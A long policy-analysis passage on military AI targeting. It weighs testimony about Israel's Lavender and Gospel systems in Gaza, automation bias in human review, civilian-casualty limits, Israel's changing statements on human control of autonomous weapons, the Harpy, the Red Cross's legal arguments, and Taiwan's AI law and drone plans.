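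The same two outlets revealed Lavender in April 2024. According to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the software learns the characteristics of known militants and then looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book lists signs that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home.

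The IDF disputes this description. It told the Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He says his team ranks the results and sets a threshold, but that people make the decisions. He may have been describing a tool other than Lavender, but the military denied using any tool of this kind.

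The military's language about Gospel has changed. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The military now says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and does not generate targets on its own. Both statements could be true if "target" meant a candidate in the first and an approved target in the second. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, noted that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

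### The officers' claims and the military's replies

The Lavender investigation is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said that after 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. Previously it had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes. Analysts had built each case by hand, which was possible because the list had only a few dozen names.

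| Claim about the war's early months | Basis | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers | There is no such kill list, and a person's presence in the database does not make him a target |
| About 10 percent of those marked were not militants | Officers' description of an internal check | The tools reduce the risk of error |
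| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a target, to confirm that he was male | One officer for the time; several for the check | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different figures | Staff assess each strike individually, never by category |
| The army sometimes allowed more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander | Several officers | It does not attack when the expected harm is excessive |

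The officers said the army began to rely on Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its suggestions by hand and found that 90 percent of the people were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers were to treat Lavender's suggestions almost as orders and did not have to look at the underlying intelligence. They still had to check that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. A senior officer, B., said he did dozens of these checks a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

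The officers disagree on some points. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, according to the full text republished by Transcend Media Service. If so, it was ending around the time the army supposedly approved general use of Lavender. Another officer said that the list grew to tens of thousands only some weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. B. recalled a limit of 15 civilian deaths that fell to five and then rose again. Officers in different units may have seen different rules, but the exact dates and figures are uncertain.

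Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools, including Gospel and Lavender, used faulty data and inexact approximations, but acknowledged in its release *Gaza* that it had not been possible to document when and where the military used them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence suggested the systems were meant to increase speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody could fully test the claims without access to the systems.

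The officers' account of the review is nevertheless more persuasive than the military's reply. The officers gave specific details, some of which reflect badly on them, and at least two defended the practice. The military mostly described what its directives require. A directive that analysts "must" examine each target is compatible with testimony that many did not. To rebut the testimony, the military could publish review times, the number of suggestions that analysts rejected, or a sample of files with the names removed.

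If the officers are right, this was more than carelessness in one unit, because their superiors approved it. The army kept the rule that a human identifies each target but came to accept listening to a man's voice as a sufficient check. That would be a clear case of reinterpreting a commitment without changing the wording of the rule.

### How much a 20-second review can catch

One officer spending 20 seconds on each suggested target could review a thousand in about 5.6 hours, within a working day. If 10 percent of the suggestions are wrong, 100 of the thousand people are not militants. The table shows how many of those 100 the reviewers would approve, assuming they never reject a correct suggestion.

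| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10 percent |
| Half | 50 of 950 | 5.3 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 of 905 | 0.6 percent |

Checking the target's sex would probably leave the result close to the first row, because it catches an error only when a woman answers the phone. If a woman answered in a fifth of the wrong cases, which is only a guess, 80 of the 100 would still get through. B. said the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, which the check cannot detect. Officers also described Lavender marking police, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

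The 10 percent figure is uncertain. If the army checked 300 names, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way. More importantly, the sample measured accuracy only at the threshold then in use. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the system marked more police and civil defence staff under broader definitions of a Hamas operative. The error rate on those days was presumably higher. The figure also does not cover later mistakes, such as bombing a house after the target has left it.

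The workload does not fully explain reviews this short. +972 Magazine calculated from military statements that Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. The rate was about 135 a day in the 2021 campaign and a little over 100 in 2014. Reviewing 430 targets a day for an hour each would take 54 people working eight-hour shifts, and Kochavi had described the army's targeting division as having hundreds of officers and soldiers. Not all of them were analysts, and an hour may be too little to establish that a man is a militant. Still, the army had enough people to spend much more than 20 seconds on each target. At 20 seconds each, B.'s dozens of daily checks would have taken him well under an hour.

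The officers also cited pressure to find more targets. B. said that his superiors shouted at his team to bring them more. A source in the targeting division told +972 Magazine that the staff felt they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The pressure may have started at the top of the government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and learned that the army did not have that many approved targets. To close such a gap quickly, an army can either hire more analysts or have its existing analysts check each target less.

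### Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a wrong suggestion because of automation bias. In a 1999 laboratory study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to about 97 percent of the key events, while students with an aid responded to only about 59 percent of the events the aid missed. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the instruments showed the mistake.

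*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested a task closer to choosing targets than the students' was, in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended slightly to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers more likely to over-trust AI recommendations.

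*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar test to compare the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify aircraft in ten scenarios, giving their own answer before they see a recommendation and may change it. This design separates people who cannot identify the aircraft from people who identify it correctly but abandon that answer after seeing the recommendation. An army could test its analysts in the same way by adding known errors to the day's suggestions and counting how many they approve. It could also require analysts to record their own finding before they see the score. The officers who used Lavender reportedly began with the machine's answer instead.

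Automation bias explains only part of what the officers described. Bade, an expert who spoke to GZERO Media in 2026, said that operators in Gaza accepted recommendations "pretty uncritically" after the military had run tests and become comfortable with the margin of error. Training might correct the operators' habit of accepting recommendations uncritically, but the military's decision to tolerate that margin of error is a policy. An officer whose superiors have told him to treat the machine's recommendations as orders is obeying them when he accepts one, so training on automation bias would not address the cause.

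B. also preferred the machine because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. His concern is serious, because a grieving analyst may see militants everywhere. It supports using software to check the analyst, with each able to stop the other, but not removing the analyst's check on the software, especially when angry or frightened people are also setting the threshold.

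### Software, time and the permitted number of deaths

The officers' testimony describes at least two causes of the deaths in Gaza besides the Lavender software: the time allowed for review and the number of civilian deaths the army was prepared to accept. A short review lets the software's mistakes through, whereas a high limit on civilian deaths would lead to civilian deaths even if Lavender never made a mistake. Public debate often treats the software as the cause of the deaths. The software may well be unfit for its purpose, and *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concludes from an analysis of Lavender that the system violates humanitarian law.

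The table compares them using the same 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and a limit of 15 civilian deaths for each strike. Wrongly marked men also count as civilians. Each figure is the highest number of civilians who could die without anyone exceeding the limit.

| What changes | Strikes | Maximum civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; reviewers catch no errors | 1,000 | 15,100 |
| Better software or longer reviews remove every error | 900 | 13,500 |
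| The limit falls from 15 to 5, with no errors caught | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| Both | 900 | 4,500 |

These figures are maximums, and actual deaths would be lower because many houses hold fewer people. On these assumptions, the limit, which people chose, matters about six times as much as all the errors of the software and its reviewers combined. One officer, A., said that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many deaths. An American general who helped to run the campaign against Islamic State said that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. He had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

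The military denies that it had a fixed limit for junior militants. It says commanders weigh each strike separately, using all the information available at the time. If so, the policy described in the table did not exist. But the earlier investigation, which had a partly different set of witnesses, described a similar policy, a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5" that authorised attacks on every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths.

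People also decide when to attack and which bombs to use. Officers said that the army attacked junior militants at home at night because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs because it did not want to waste expensive ones on them. CNN reported in December 2023 that US intelligence estimated about 45 percent of the munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. The military told the Guardian that "the clear majority" were guided. The two statements differ little, and neither shows which kind of bomb was used on junior militants.

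The causes interact. Without software, the army could not have listed tens of thousands of people, so a generous limit would have applied to far fewer strikes. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald carried, the military said, however, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. Software might make each strike more accurate and still increase total deaths. If it halved the civilian deaths per strike and tripled the number of strikes, 50 percent more civilians would die.

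### New testimony since 2025

In a 2025 joint investigation with the Guardian, Abraham reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as killed by May of that year, which implied that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians. Israeli officials had generally claimed that one or two civilians died for each militant killed. The 83 percent figure treats everyone outside the database as a civilian, so it is too high if many militants died without Israeli intelligence recording it. It also covers the whole war, including strikes that used neither Gospel nor Lavender.

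In the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), which appeared in September 2026, 24 Israeli intelligence officers describe how the army approved civilian deaths before each strike, according to NAZA Documentary, a website about the film. The title is the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and the directors present the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. The film has many more witnesses than the six of 2024, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because one of its directors reported the Lavender investigation and some of the witnesses may be the same people.

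Israel condemned the documentary *NAZA* when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, so the condemnation is little help in judging the testimony. Zlochin (2026) is more specific in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. He doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and argues that the film presents a system for minimising casualties as one for mass killing. The first objection is partly reasonable, because an officer who marks a house may not know what the commander considered afterwards. It is much weaker when officers describe their own work, as B. does when he recounts his checks. On the second, both sides accept that the army estimated civilian deaths in advance. Whether the estimates protected anyone depends on how many deaths the commanders then accepted.

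The military updated its published account about five weeks after the film premiered in Venice, but it still maintains that neither tool selects targets and that a commander approves every strike. According to Ben Daniel, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted in January 2026 that around 70,000 people had died in Gaza, a figure close to the Gaza Health Ministry's count. The military had previously disputed this figure.

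### The campaigns against Iran

The 2026 war with Iran tested the same procedure under different conditions. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and Unit 8200 had spent several years learning to follow the movements of Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israeli officers brought a "target bank" of thousands of sites, each already matched with munitions, to joint planning with the Americans, according to a report in The Economist summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. An analyst could have had months to check the evidence for a headquarters on such a list.

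The same report quotes a European general with direct knowledge of both countries' operations, who said Israel has allowed its decision-support systems more autonomy in generating targets than he would ever have been allowed. His remark doesn't contradict the military's claim that people decide, because he was talking about generating targets, not approving attacks. It suggests that Israel kept relying on such systems after the emergency of October 2023.

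Mobile missile launchers leave far less time because they can fire and drive away. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, the Israeli military said it had begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with some independence, in classified systems. Among other tasks, it used AI to detect launchers and coordinate hundreds of strikes in Iran and Lebanon. Officials said operations on this scale would be impossible without this integration of people and machines. If so, a commander who distrusts the software cannot stop using it and keep the same pace.

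American forces fought in the same war and gave the same assurance as the Israelis. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said a human always makes the final decision. The United States carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day, slightly more than Israel's rate in Gaza in 2023. Cooper also said that AI had cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. He presented this as an advantage, and it is one if the machine only gathers the documents faster, but if the seconds include the human's assessment, that speed is hard to reconcile with his assurance that a human decides.

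Human analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence that armies typically collect, according to US officers in a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. Software can search the rest, but a person reviewing a proposed strike then depends on it to find the evidence both for and against the strike. If it shows her a man's calls to militants but omits the message in which he sells his phone, she may review the file carefully and still approve the wrong target.

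Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the unit responsible for Israel's new command systems, said in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now has the same system with the same data. This prevents many misunderstandings, but it could also make it more likely that several reviewers rely on the same mistaken entry. Suppose an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each catch half of all errors. If they check separate evidence, 12 or 13 of 100 wrong targets would get past all three, compared with 50 if they all read the same file and miss the same errors.

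An old-fashioned version of this failure may have caused one of the war's worst known mistakes, the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Most likely, somebody had failed to update military intelligence maps, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Checking the target against the same map would not have revealed the error, though a reviewer who compared the map with a recent photograph might have noticed the school.

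## How Israel describes the legal place of human control

The Israeli military says that a commander approves every strike, but this is its own procedure, which it can change. Israel's diplomats have not told other states that international law requires such approval. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons, Israel wrote that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to 'human control'", and that such control is not an end in itself. Israel was fighting in Gaza at the time, but its earlier statements suggest that it held this position before the war.

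### Israel's texts from 2017 to 2025

Israel's prewar texts are short speeches to CCW meetings in Geneva. Yaron (2017) spoke for Israel in November 2017, a week after the expert group's first session. *Human Element in the use of lethal force* (Segev, 2019) directly addressed the role of people in March 2019, and *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies* (Maayan) commented on the group's report later that year. The wartime texts are written submissions to the Secretary-General, one in 2024 on autonomous weapons and one in 2025 on military AI in general.

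| Subject | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Human–machine interaction deserves more study | "Always" an integral part, throughout the weapon's life cycle | No assurance; human input is one factor in legality | No assurance; personnel should exercise "appropriate care" |
| Human control | No reference | No reference; the user should limit area or time "if deemed necessary" | Not a legal requirement; may help in applying the law | A "responsible chain of human command and control" |
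| Existing law | Legal reviews deserve more study | Applies; the person who uses the weapon is responsible | Applies fully and is sufficient | Applies; states should take steps such as legal reviews |
| Benefits of autonomy | Possible military and humanitarian benefits | Better precision, less collateral damage, less risk to soldiers and civilians | Can help armies comply with the law | Can help armies comply; states should not stigmatise the technology |
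| Proper forum | The CCW is the "most appropriate" | The CCW is the appropriate forum | The CCW is the "most suitable"; other initiatives risk fragmentation | Inclusive multilateral discussions, with no single forum named |

Israel's position changes little in the last three rows, apart from its 2024 claim that existing law is sufficient. It changes more in the first two. In 2019 Israel assured other states that human judgement would always be part of the process, but it did not repeat this in either wartime submission. How much Israel withdrew by leaving this out depends on what the assurance covered.

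### What "human judgment" meant before the war

Segev told the experts that "human judgment will always be an integral part of any process regarding LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). He wanted them to consider the weapon's entire life cycle instead of "a limited slice of the process". On this view, people exercise judgement when they program, test, review and approve the weapon, and when they decide to use it.

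A drone that hunts for army trucks along a road, with no human contact after take-off, would still satisfy Segev's formula, because people designed it, approved it and chose the road. The user should restrict the drone to an area or a period if the law requires it, but Segev did not say who decides whether it does, though presumably the user would.

Israel had already taken this view in 2016. Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, listed the stages at which people would apply judgement, from research to the decision to employ the weapon, but did not include the choice of an individual target. Two days earlier, the United States' *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) had similarly argued for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over "meaningful human control". It also said that the relationship between person and machine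 extends beyond the moment of deciding to engage a target.

Yaron's 2016 statement also contains Israel's firmest relevant commitment, because it describes a binding military directive. A military lawyer must review each new weapon before the army formally approves the project, and must answer three questions:

1. Can soldiers use the weapon in a way that distinguishes between lawful and unlawful targets?
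2. Would it cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
3. Does a treaty that binds Israel, or customary law, prohibit or restrict this type of weapon?

The questions in Israel's legal reviews of weapons do not cover who picks the target. The reviewing lawyer can attach restrictions, which the army must write into its operational directives, but she considers only the weapon's planned uses and normal circumstances. Israel conducts these reviews voluntarily, since it has not joined Additional Protocol I. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), by Gerald Mako, they resemble the reviews that the Protocol requires, but Israel leaves open how much human involvement a weapon needs.

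Israel's treatment of predictability also shifted. In 2016 Yaron said that a weapon should be reliable and its operation predictable. In 2024 Israel said that concepts such as predictability, reliability and human control are not themselves rules of humanitarian law. The statements are compatible, since an army can insist on predictable weapons as good practice without accepting a separate legal rule. But the later wording is more useful to a lawyer defending a weapon that behaved in a way its user did not expect.

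### How the 2024 and 2025 submissions fit together

In 2025 Israel reported that it had "recently endorsed" the Political Declaration. It also listed principles it considered widely shared, including that states should ensure accountability for military AI by operating it within a responsible chain of human command and control. This may look like a reversal, because a year earlier Israel had denied that the law requires human control.

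The denial and the declaration are compatible, partly because the denial was about law and the declaration is a voluntary policy. A government can follow a practice and still deny that the law requires it. "Control" also means something different in the two submissions. In "command and control", it refers to commanders' authority over their forces. If a captain launches an autonomous drone on a colonel's orders, the drone is operating within a human chain of command, even if neither officer can stop it or knows what it will hit.

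The phrase therefore excludes very little. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) pointed out that chains of command "will and must always be human", and argued that real accountability also requires meaningful human control of the weapon. Israel and the other CCW members had already accepted a human chain of command in the 2019 guiding principles, so the phrase was not a wartime concession.

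The declaration also calls for measures such as training against automation bias and a way to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. Israel's 2025 list includes legal reviews and oversight by senior officials but neither of these measures. Israel presented the list as a selection, so it remains committed to the measures it left out. Still, training against automation bias is the measure most relevant to the hasty reviews that officers described in Gaza.

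Israel's endorsement is evidence against the simple view that war makes a state accept fewer commitments. Israel declined to endorse the first REAIM document in February 2023, eight months before the Hamas attack, Ynetnews reported. When Israel and Ukraine were missing from the Political Declaration that November, DailyAI speculated in *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* that they had stayed away because both were using AI in their wars. Both then joined while still fighting. Israel may have joined because the declaration did not require it to give up any weapon and is led by the United States, its closest ally. The same reasons may explain why it joined an initiative outside the CCW so soon after warning that such initiatives could fragment the debate on autonomous weapons.

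### The Harpy

The Harpy, made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Soldiers launch it from a vehicle behind the front, and its sensor finds enemy radars by their signals. Nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and "Fire and Forget".

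According to DIMSE's *The Harpy*, Israel sold Harpys to China in 1995. That was 19 years before the CCW took up autonomous weapons. The Harpy could work without a person or modern AI because a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. IAI's later Harop has a camera instead of the radar seeker and keeps a person in the loop, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022).

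The Harpy easily passes Segev's test because engineers decided that it would attack radars, and a commander decides when and where to launch it. Both decisions are human judgements, although the weapon selects the target.

The Harpy is harder to reconcile with another part of Israel's pre-war position. In 2017 Yaron referred to the "futuristic nature" of lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2019 Maayan described them as "weapons that do not yet exist". By then the Harpy had been on the market for more than two decades. Israel may not have counted it as a lethal autonomous weapon, in which case the assurance about human judgement never applied to it. If Israel did count it, Maayan was wrong, and the assurance allowed a fire-and-forget weapon that selects its own targets. In both cases, Israel had not promised to give up such weapons.

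The first explanation is more likely. In 2024 Israel insisted that the talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapons, not autonomous weapons in general, and it may regard the Harpy as a weapon against equipment, although radars often have crews and the explosion can kill them. Mako writes that in Israeli weapons the decision to use lethal force "remains entirely a human one". That fits the Harop and the other weapons he examines in detail, but not IAI's description of the Harpy.

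Israel also argued for a narrow definition in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said the essential question is who determines the target, rather than exactly when that choice takes effect. Once a person has determined a specific target, she said, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". On this view, the definition would cover a Harpy sent to find any radar in a valley but not one sent against a single known radar, even if it circled for an hour before diving. Brazil objected that a weapon could fall outside the definition in this way even if its operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack.

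### Whether the war changed the position

Israel's position on human control mostly did not change after the war began. In its pre-war statements, Israel neither promised that a person would approve each target nor accepted human control as a legal duty. Its general approach to the talks was also stable. In *2019 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Maayan (2019) praised the CCW's achievements as those with "the greatest practical effect on the ground", and Israel used the same words in 2024.

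Israel had reasons to avoid new limits on its weapons long before October 2023. *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Antebi, 2018), an article for an Israeli security think tank, concluded that Israel had no incentive to support limits on its future fighting beyond those already in international law. Israel makes and exports autonomous weapons, and two of its adversaries, Iran and Lebanon, had not joined the CCW. According to Antebi, Israel said at the CCW in April 2018 that weapons should not be described as making decisions by themselves, because people operate all of them. On that view, every weapon is by definition under human judgement, so a promise of human judgement would not rule out any weapon.

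Israel's military lawyers were also familiar with the legal argument. In *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference*, Ney (2019), then the Pentagon's general counsel, told the Israeli military's law conference that proposals for a new principle of "human control" rested on incorrect factual and legal premises. His speech is evidence of the American view, but Israel's 2024 submission takes a similar position.

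Israel did go from not mentioning human control to denying that the law requires it, and it left out its earlier assurance about human judgement. The war may have contributed, since a state whose air strikes are under scrutiny has good reason to resist a new legal standard. A more ordinary explanation is that governments tend to object to a clause when it is about to be drafted. In 2017 the GGE on LAWS was still discussing what an autonomous weapon is. By 2024 it had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, and its December 2025 draft included a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The texts compared here include none from between 2019 and 2024, so the harder line may date from before the war.

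Critics of the war in Gaza therefore cannot use these statements to show that Israel broke a promise of human control. They have a better case under the Israeli military's own targeting rules, which require an analyst to examine each target.

### The case that context decides legality

The best argument for Israel's reading is that humanitarian law regulates what an attack does to people, which human control does not reliably determine. A pilot in full control of her aircraft can still bomb a bus. A Harpy sent against a warship's radar in an empty stretch of sea may endanger no civilians, although nobody can call it back. The same Harpy, under the same degree of control, might be unlawful if launched over a city where an airport radar is also transmitting. For this reason, Israel argued in 2024 that it is problematic to discuss a weapon's legality by looking only at its capabilities, without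 considering the operational context and the type and level of human input.

Long practice also supports the argument. In September 2026, China reminded the experts that weapons that activate passively, so that the operator cannot determine when they engage, date back to the First World War. Czechia pointed out that a system defending against many incoming threats may have to engage a large number of them very quickly. If a person had to approve each interception, the people the system protects could be killed.

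Human control might still be a duty under customary law, which binds states without a treaty. But a custom requires states to follow a practice consistently and to believe that the law obliges them to do so. At the September session, Turkey argued that human control has not reached that threshold, although it fully supports such control as policy. The United States also denied that the concept has customary status. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations transcript. Turkey nonetheless put on record its understanding that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing session.

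Israel is probably right on the narrow point, since the main treaties contain no such rule and a customary rule is hard to establish while several military powers deny that it exists.

### The Red Cross's reply

The Red Cross can concede that point, because its argument does not depend on finding the words "human control" in a treaty. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues from duties that nearly everyone accepts:

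1. The law's duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I, for instance, addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. To fulfil these duties, people have to judge particular circumstances, such as whether a building is a military objective at the time.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will strike, or when and where.
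4. She must therefore assess, before activating it, every strike it could make in the whole area and period, including foreseeable changes.
5. She can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but the Red Cross considers the duty to take precautions part of customary law, which would bind Israel too. If the argument is correct, existing law requires limits on autonomous weapons. Segev's condition, "if deemed necessary", would then always be met, and the commander could decide only how strict the limits should be.

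The Harpy is one of the easier cases for this argument. A military radar is a military objective "by nature", so its status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts it with a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily before it returns to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objectives by nature, including military radars. The Harpy could therefore remain in service under that restriction. But the ICRC also wants effective supervision and a way to intervene in time, which a fire-and-forget weapon may not provide.

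Israel considers existing law sufficient. The Red Cross disagrees and presents some of its proposals, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as additions to that law, thus accepting that the law does not expressly contain all the limits it wants. The law review essay *Programmed to Obey* (2025) goes further, suggesting that autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the law even if armies used them strictly within its rules.

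Israel's premise that context decides legality also creates a difficulty for its position, because the context that matters is the one in which the weapon strikes. Suppose a commander launches a Harpy at noon against a radar in an open field. At 12.40 the radar's crew parks it beside a hospital, and at 12.50 the Harpy dives. The commander judged the situation correctly at launch, but it had changed by the time of the strike. Israel could reply that she should have foreseen the move and set a shorter time limit. The Red Cross would agree, since it too holds that the user must make her assessment before activation.

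The two sides are therefore closer than their wording makes them seem. They disagree about whether limits are a general condition or something for the commander to decide, and whether anyone must be able to act if the situation changes. In September 2026 Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Germany worried that these words could imply constant oversight, which it said the law does not require. Austria would not accept any wording that made a one-off authorisation sufficient.

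The Red Cross has the stronger argument on limits. A commander who doesn't limit where or how long a weapon may search cannot credibly claim to have assessed every strike it might make. Israel's formula lets commanders decide that no limits are necessary, and in wartime they are under more pressure than anyone to do so.

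## Taiwan's rules and drone purchases under threat of attack

Taiwan is preparing for an invasion that may never come, so it can still set limits on its drones before any commander has to use them in combat. Between December 2025 and August 2026, its parliament, the Legislative Yuan, passed a general act on AI and an act on buying unmanned vehicles. The AI act does not require a person to approve an attack, and published accounts of the purchasing act mention no such requirement. The government wants to buy more than 200,000 drones.

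### How the AI Basic Act treats defence

Taiwan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* (人工智慧基本法, 2026) took effect on 14 January 2026. None of its 20 articles mentions the armed forces or weapons, even to exempt them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, expressly excludes systems used only for military purposes.

Judging by its wording, the Taiwanese act probably covers the military. It defines AI as a system capable of autonomous operation that takes in data or senses its surroundings and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions affecting a physical or virtual environment. A drone whose software recognises a landing craft and steers into it fits that definition. The act gives most duties to "the government" without qualification, and each ministry handles matters within its remit, so the Ministry of National Defense would apply the act to weapons.

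| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for an attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Government should respect human autonomy and allow human oversight when it promotes AI | Vague; an officer who chooses the area and the time might count as overseeing the drone |
| 5 | Government should avoid uses of AI that unlawfully harm life, body, freedom or property | Little, since killing enemy soldiers within the law of war is not unlawful |
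| 16 | Ministries set risk-based rules as needed | The Defence Ministry judges whether it needs any |
| 18 | Government brings its rules into line within two years | A deadline of 14 January 2028 |
| 19 | Agencies that use AI assess the risks and adopt rules of use or internal controls | A duty to have some rule, but not to publish it or to include human approval |

Article 19 applies to agencies that use AI to "perform duties or provide services". This seems to include the military, because defending the island is plainly one of the government's duties and lawmakers did not exempt defence. A ministry lawyer could object that the wording better describes civilian offices than drone units. The act's promoters did have industry in mind. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in its summary *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, presents the act as a way to speed up innovation.

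Even on this reading, the act requires little. It has no penalties, and an officer who sends a drone to attack any ship in a ten-kilometre square could claim that her choice of the square was the human oversight. The act neither excludes weapons nor contains any provisions written for them. Taiwanese lawyers had noticed this problem early. In *人工智慧監管法律—獨漏自主性武器之規範？*, 陳 (2023) asked whether autonomous weapons were the only thing AI regulation left out.

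### What the Defence Ministry and its officers have said

The ministry's public statements are mainly about acquiring the technology. Its Armaments Bureau wrote in October 2025 that the forces must "swiftly and flexibly adopt" civilian technologies such as AI and unmanned systems (Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, *Important Policies*, 2025). The ministry told the legislature in a June 2024 report that it planned to obtain nearly 1,000 drones with AI and machine learning that year (Tu and Shan, *MND to acquire 1,000 AI drones this year*). In March 2026 it presented its plan for more than 200,000 drones to a legislative committee, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University.

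The ministry does not appear to have promised publicly that a person will approve each attack. This finding is less certain than the one about the AI act, whose full text is public, because a minister's answer in committee is easy to miss and some briefings are secret. The ministry gave lawmakers one such secret briefing, on the special defence budget, on 19 January 2026, according to Ocon (2026) in *Weekly Security Review*. There may also be internal orders on autonomous weapons.

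Taiwan's officers and scholars have considered human control of weapons. In the navy's journal, Colonel Chen Chien-yuan warned that fully automated warships would raise the question of whether a machine may open fire on its own authority (*「人工智慧ＡＩ」無人艦艇軍事倫理問題初探*). He also asked whether Taiwan should heed international calls to stop developing AI weapons, but left the question open. *AI自主性武器系統之國際規範秩序* (林, 2024), written by a political scientist and first drafted in 2020, proposes rules for military algorithms based on meaningful human control. *科技創新下的法律挑戰* (2024), published in the military law journal, includes a section on controlling military AI to avoid disaster.

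Other officers stress speed. In *AI技術在城鎮作戰中的應用*, 林 and 黃, a major and a colonel, draw on Ukrainian and Israeli experience to argue that special forces should use AI to tell friend from foe and make decisions faster in city fighting. They note that an enemy could use a dense population as cover. Mistaken identifications would do the most harm in such places, where officers in a hurry would also be least likely to catch them.

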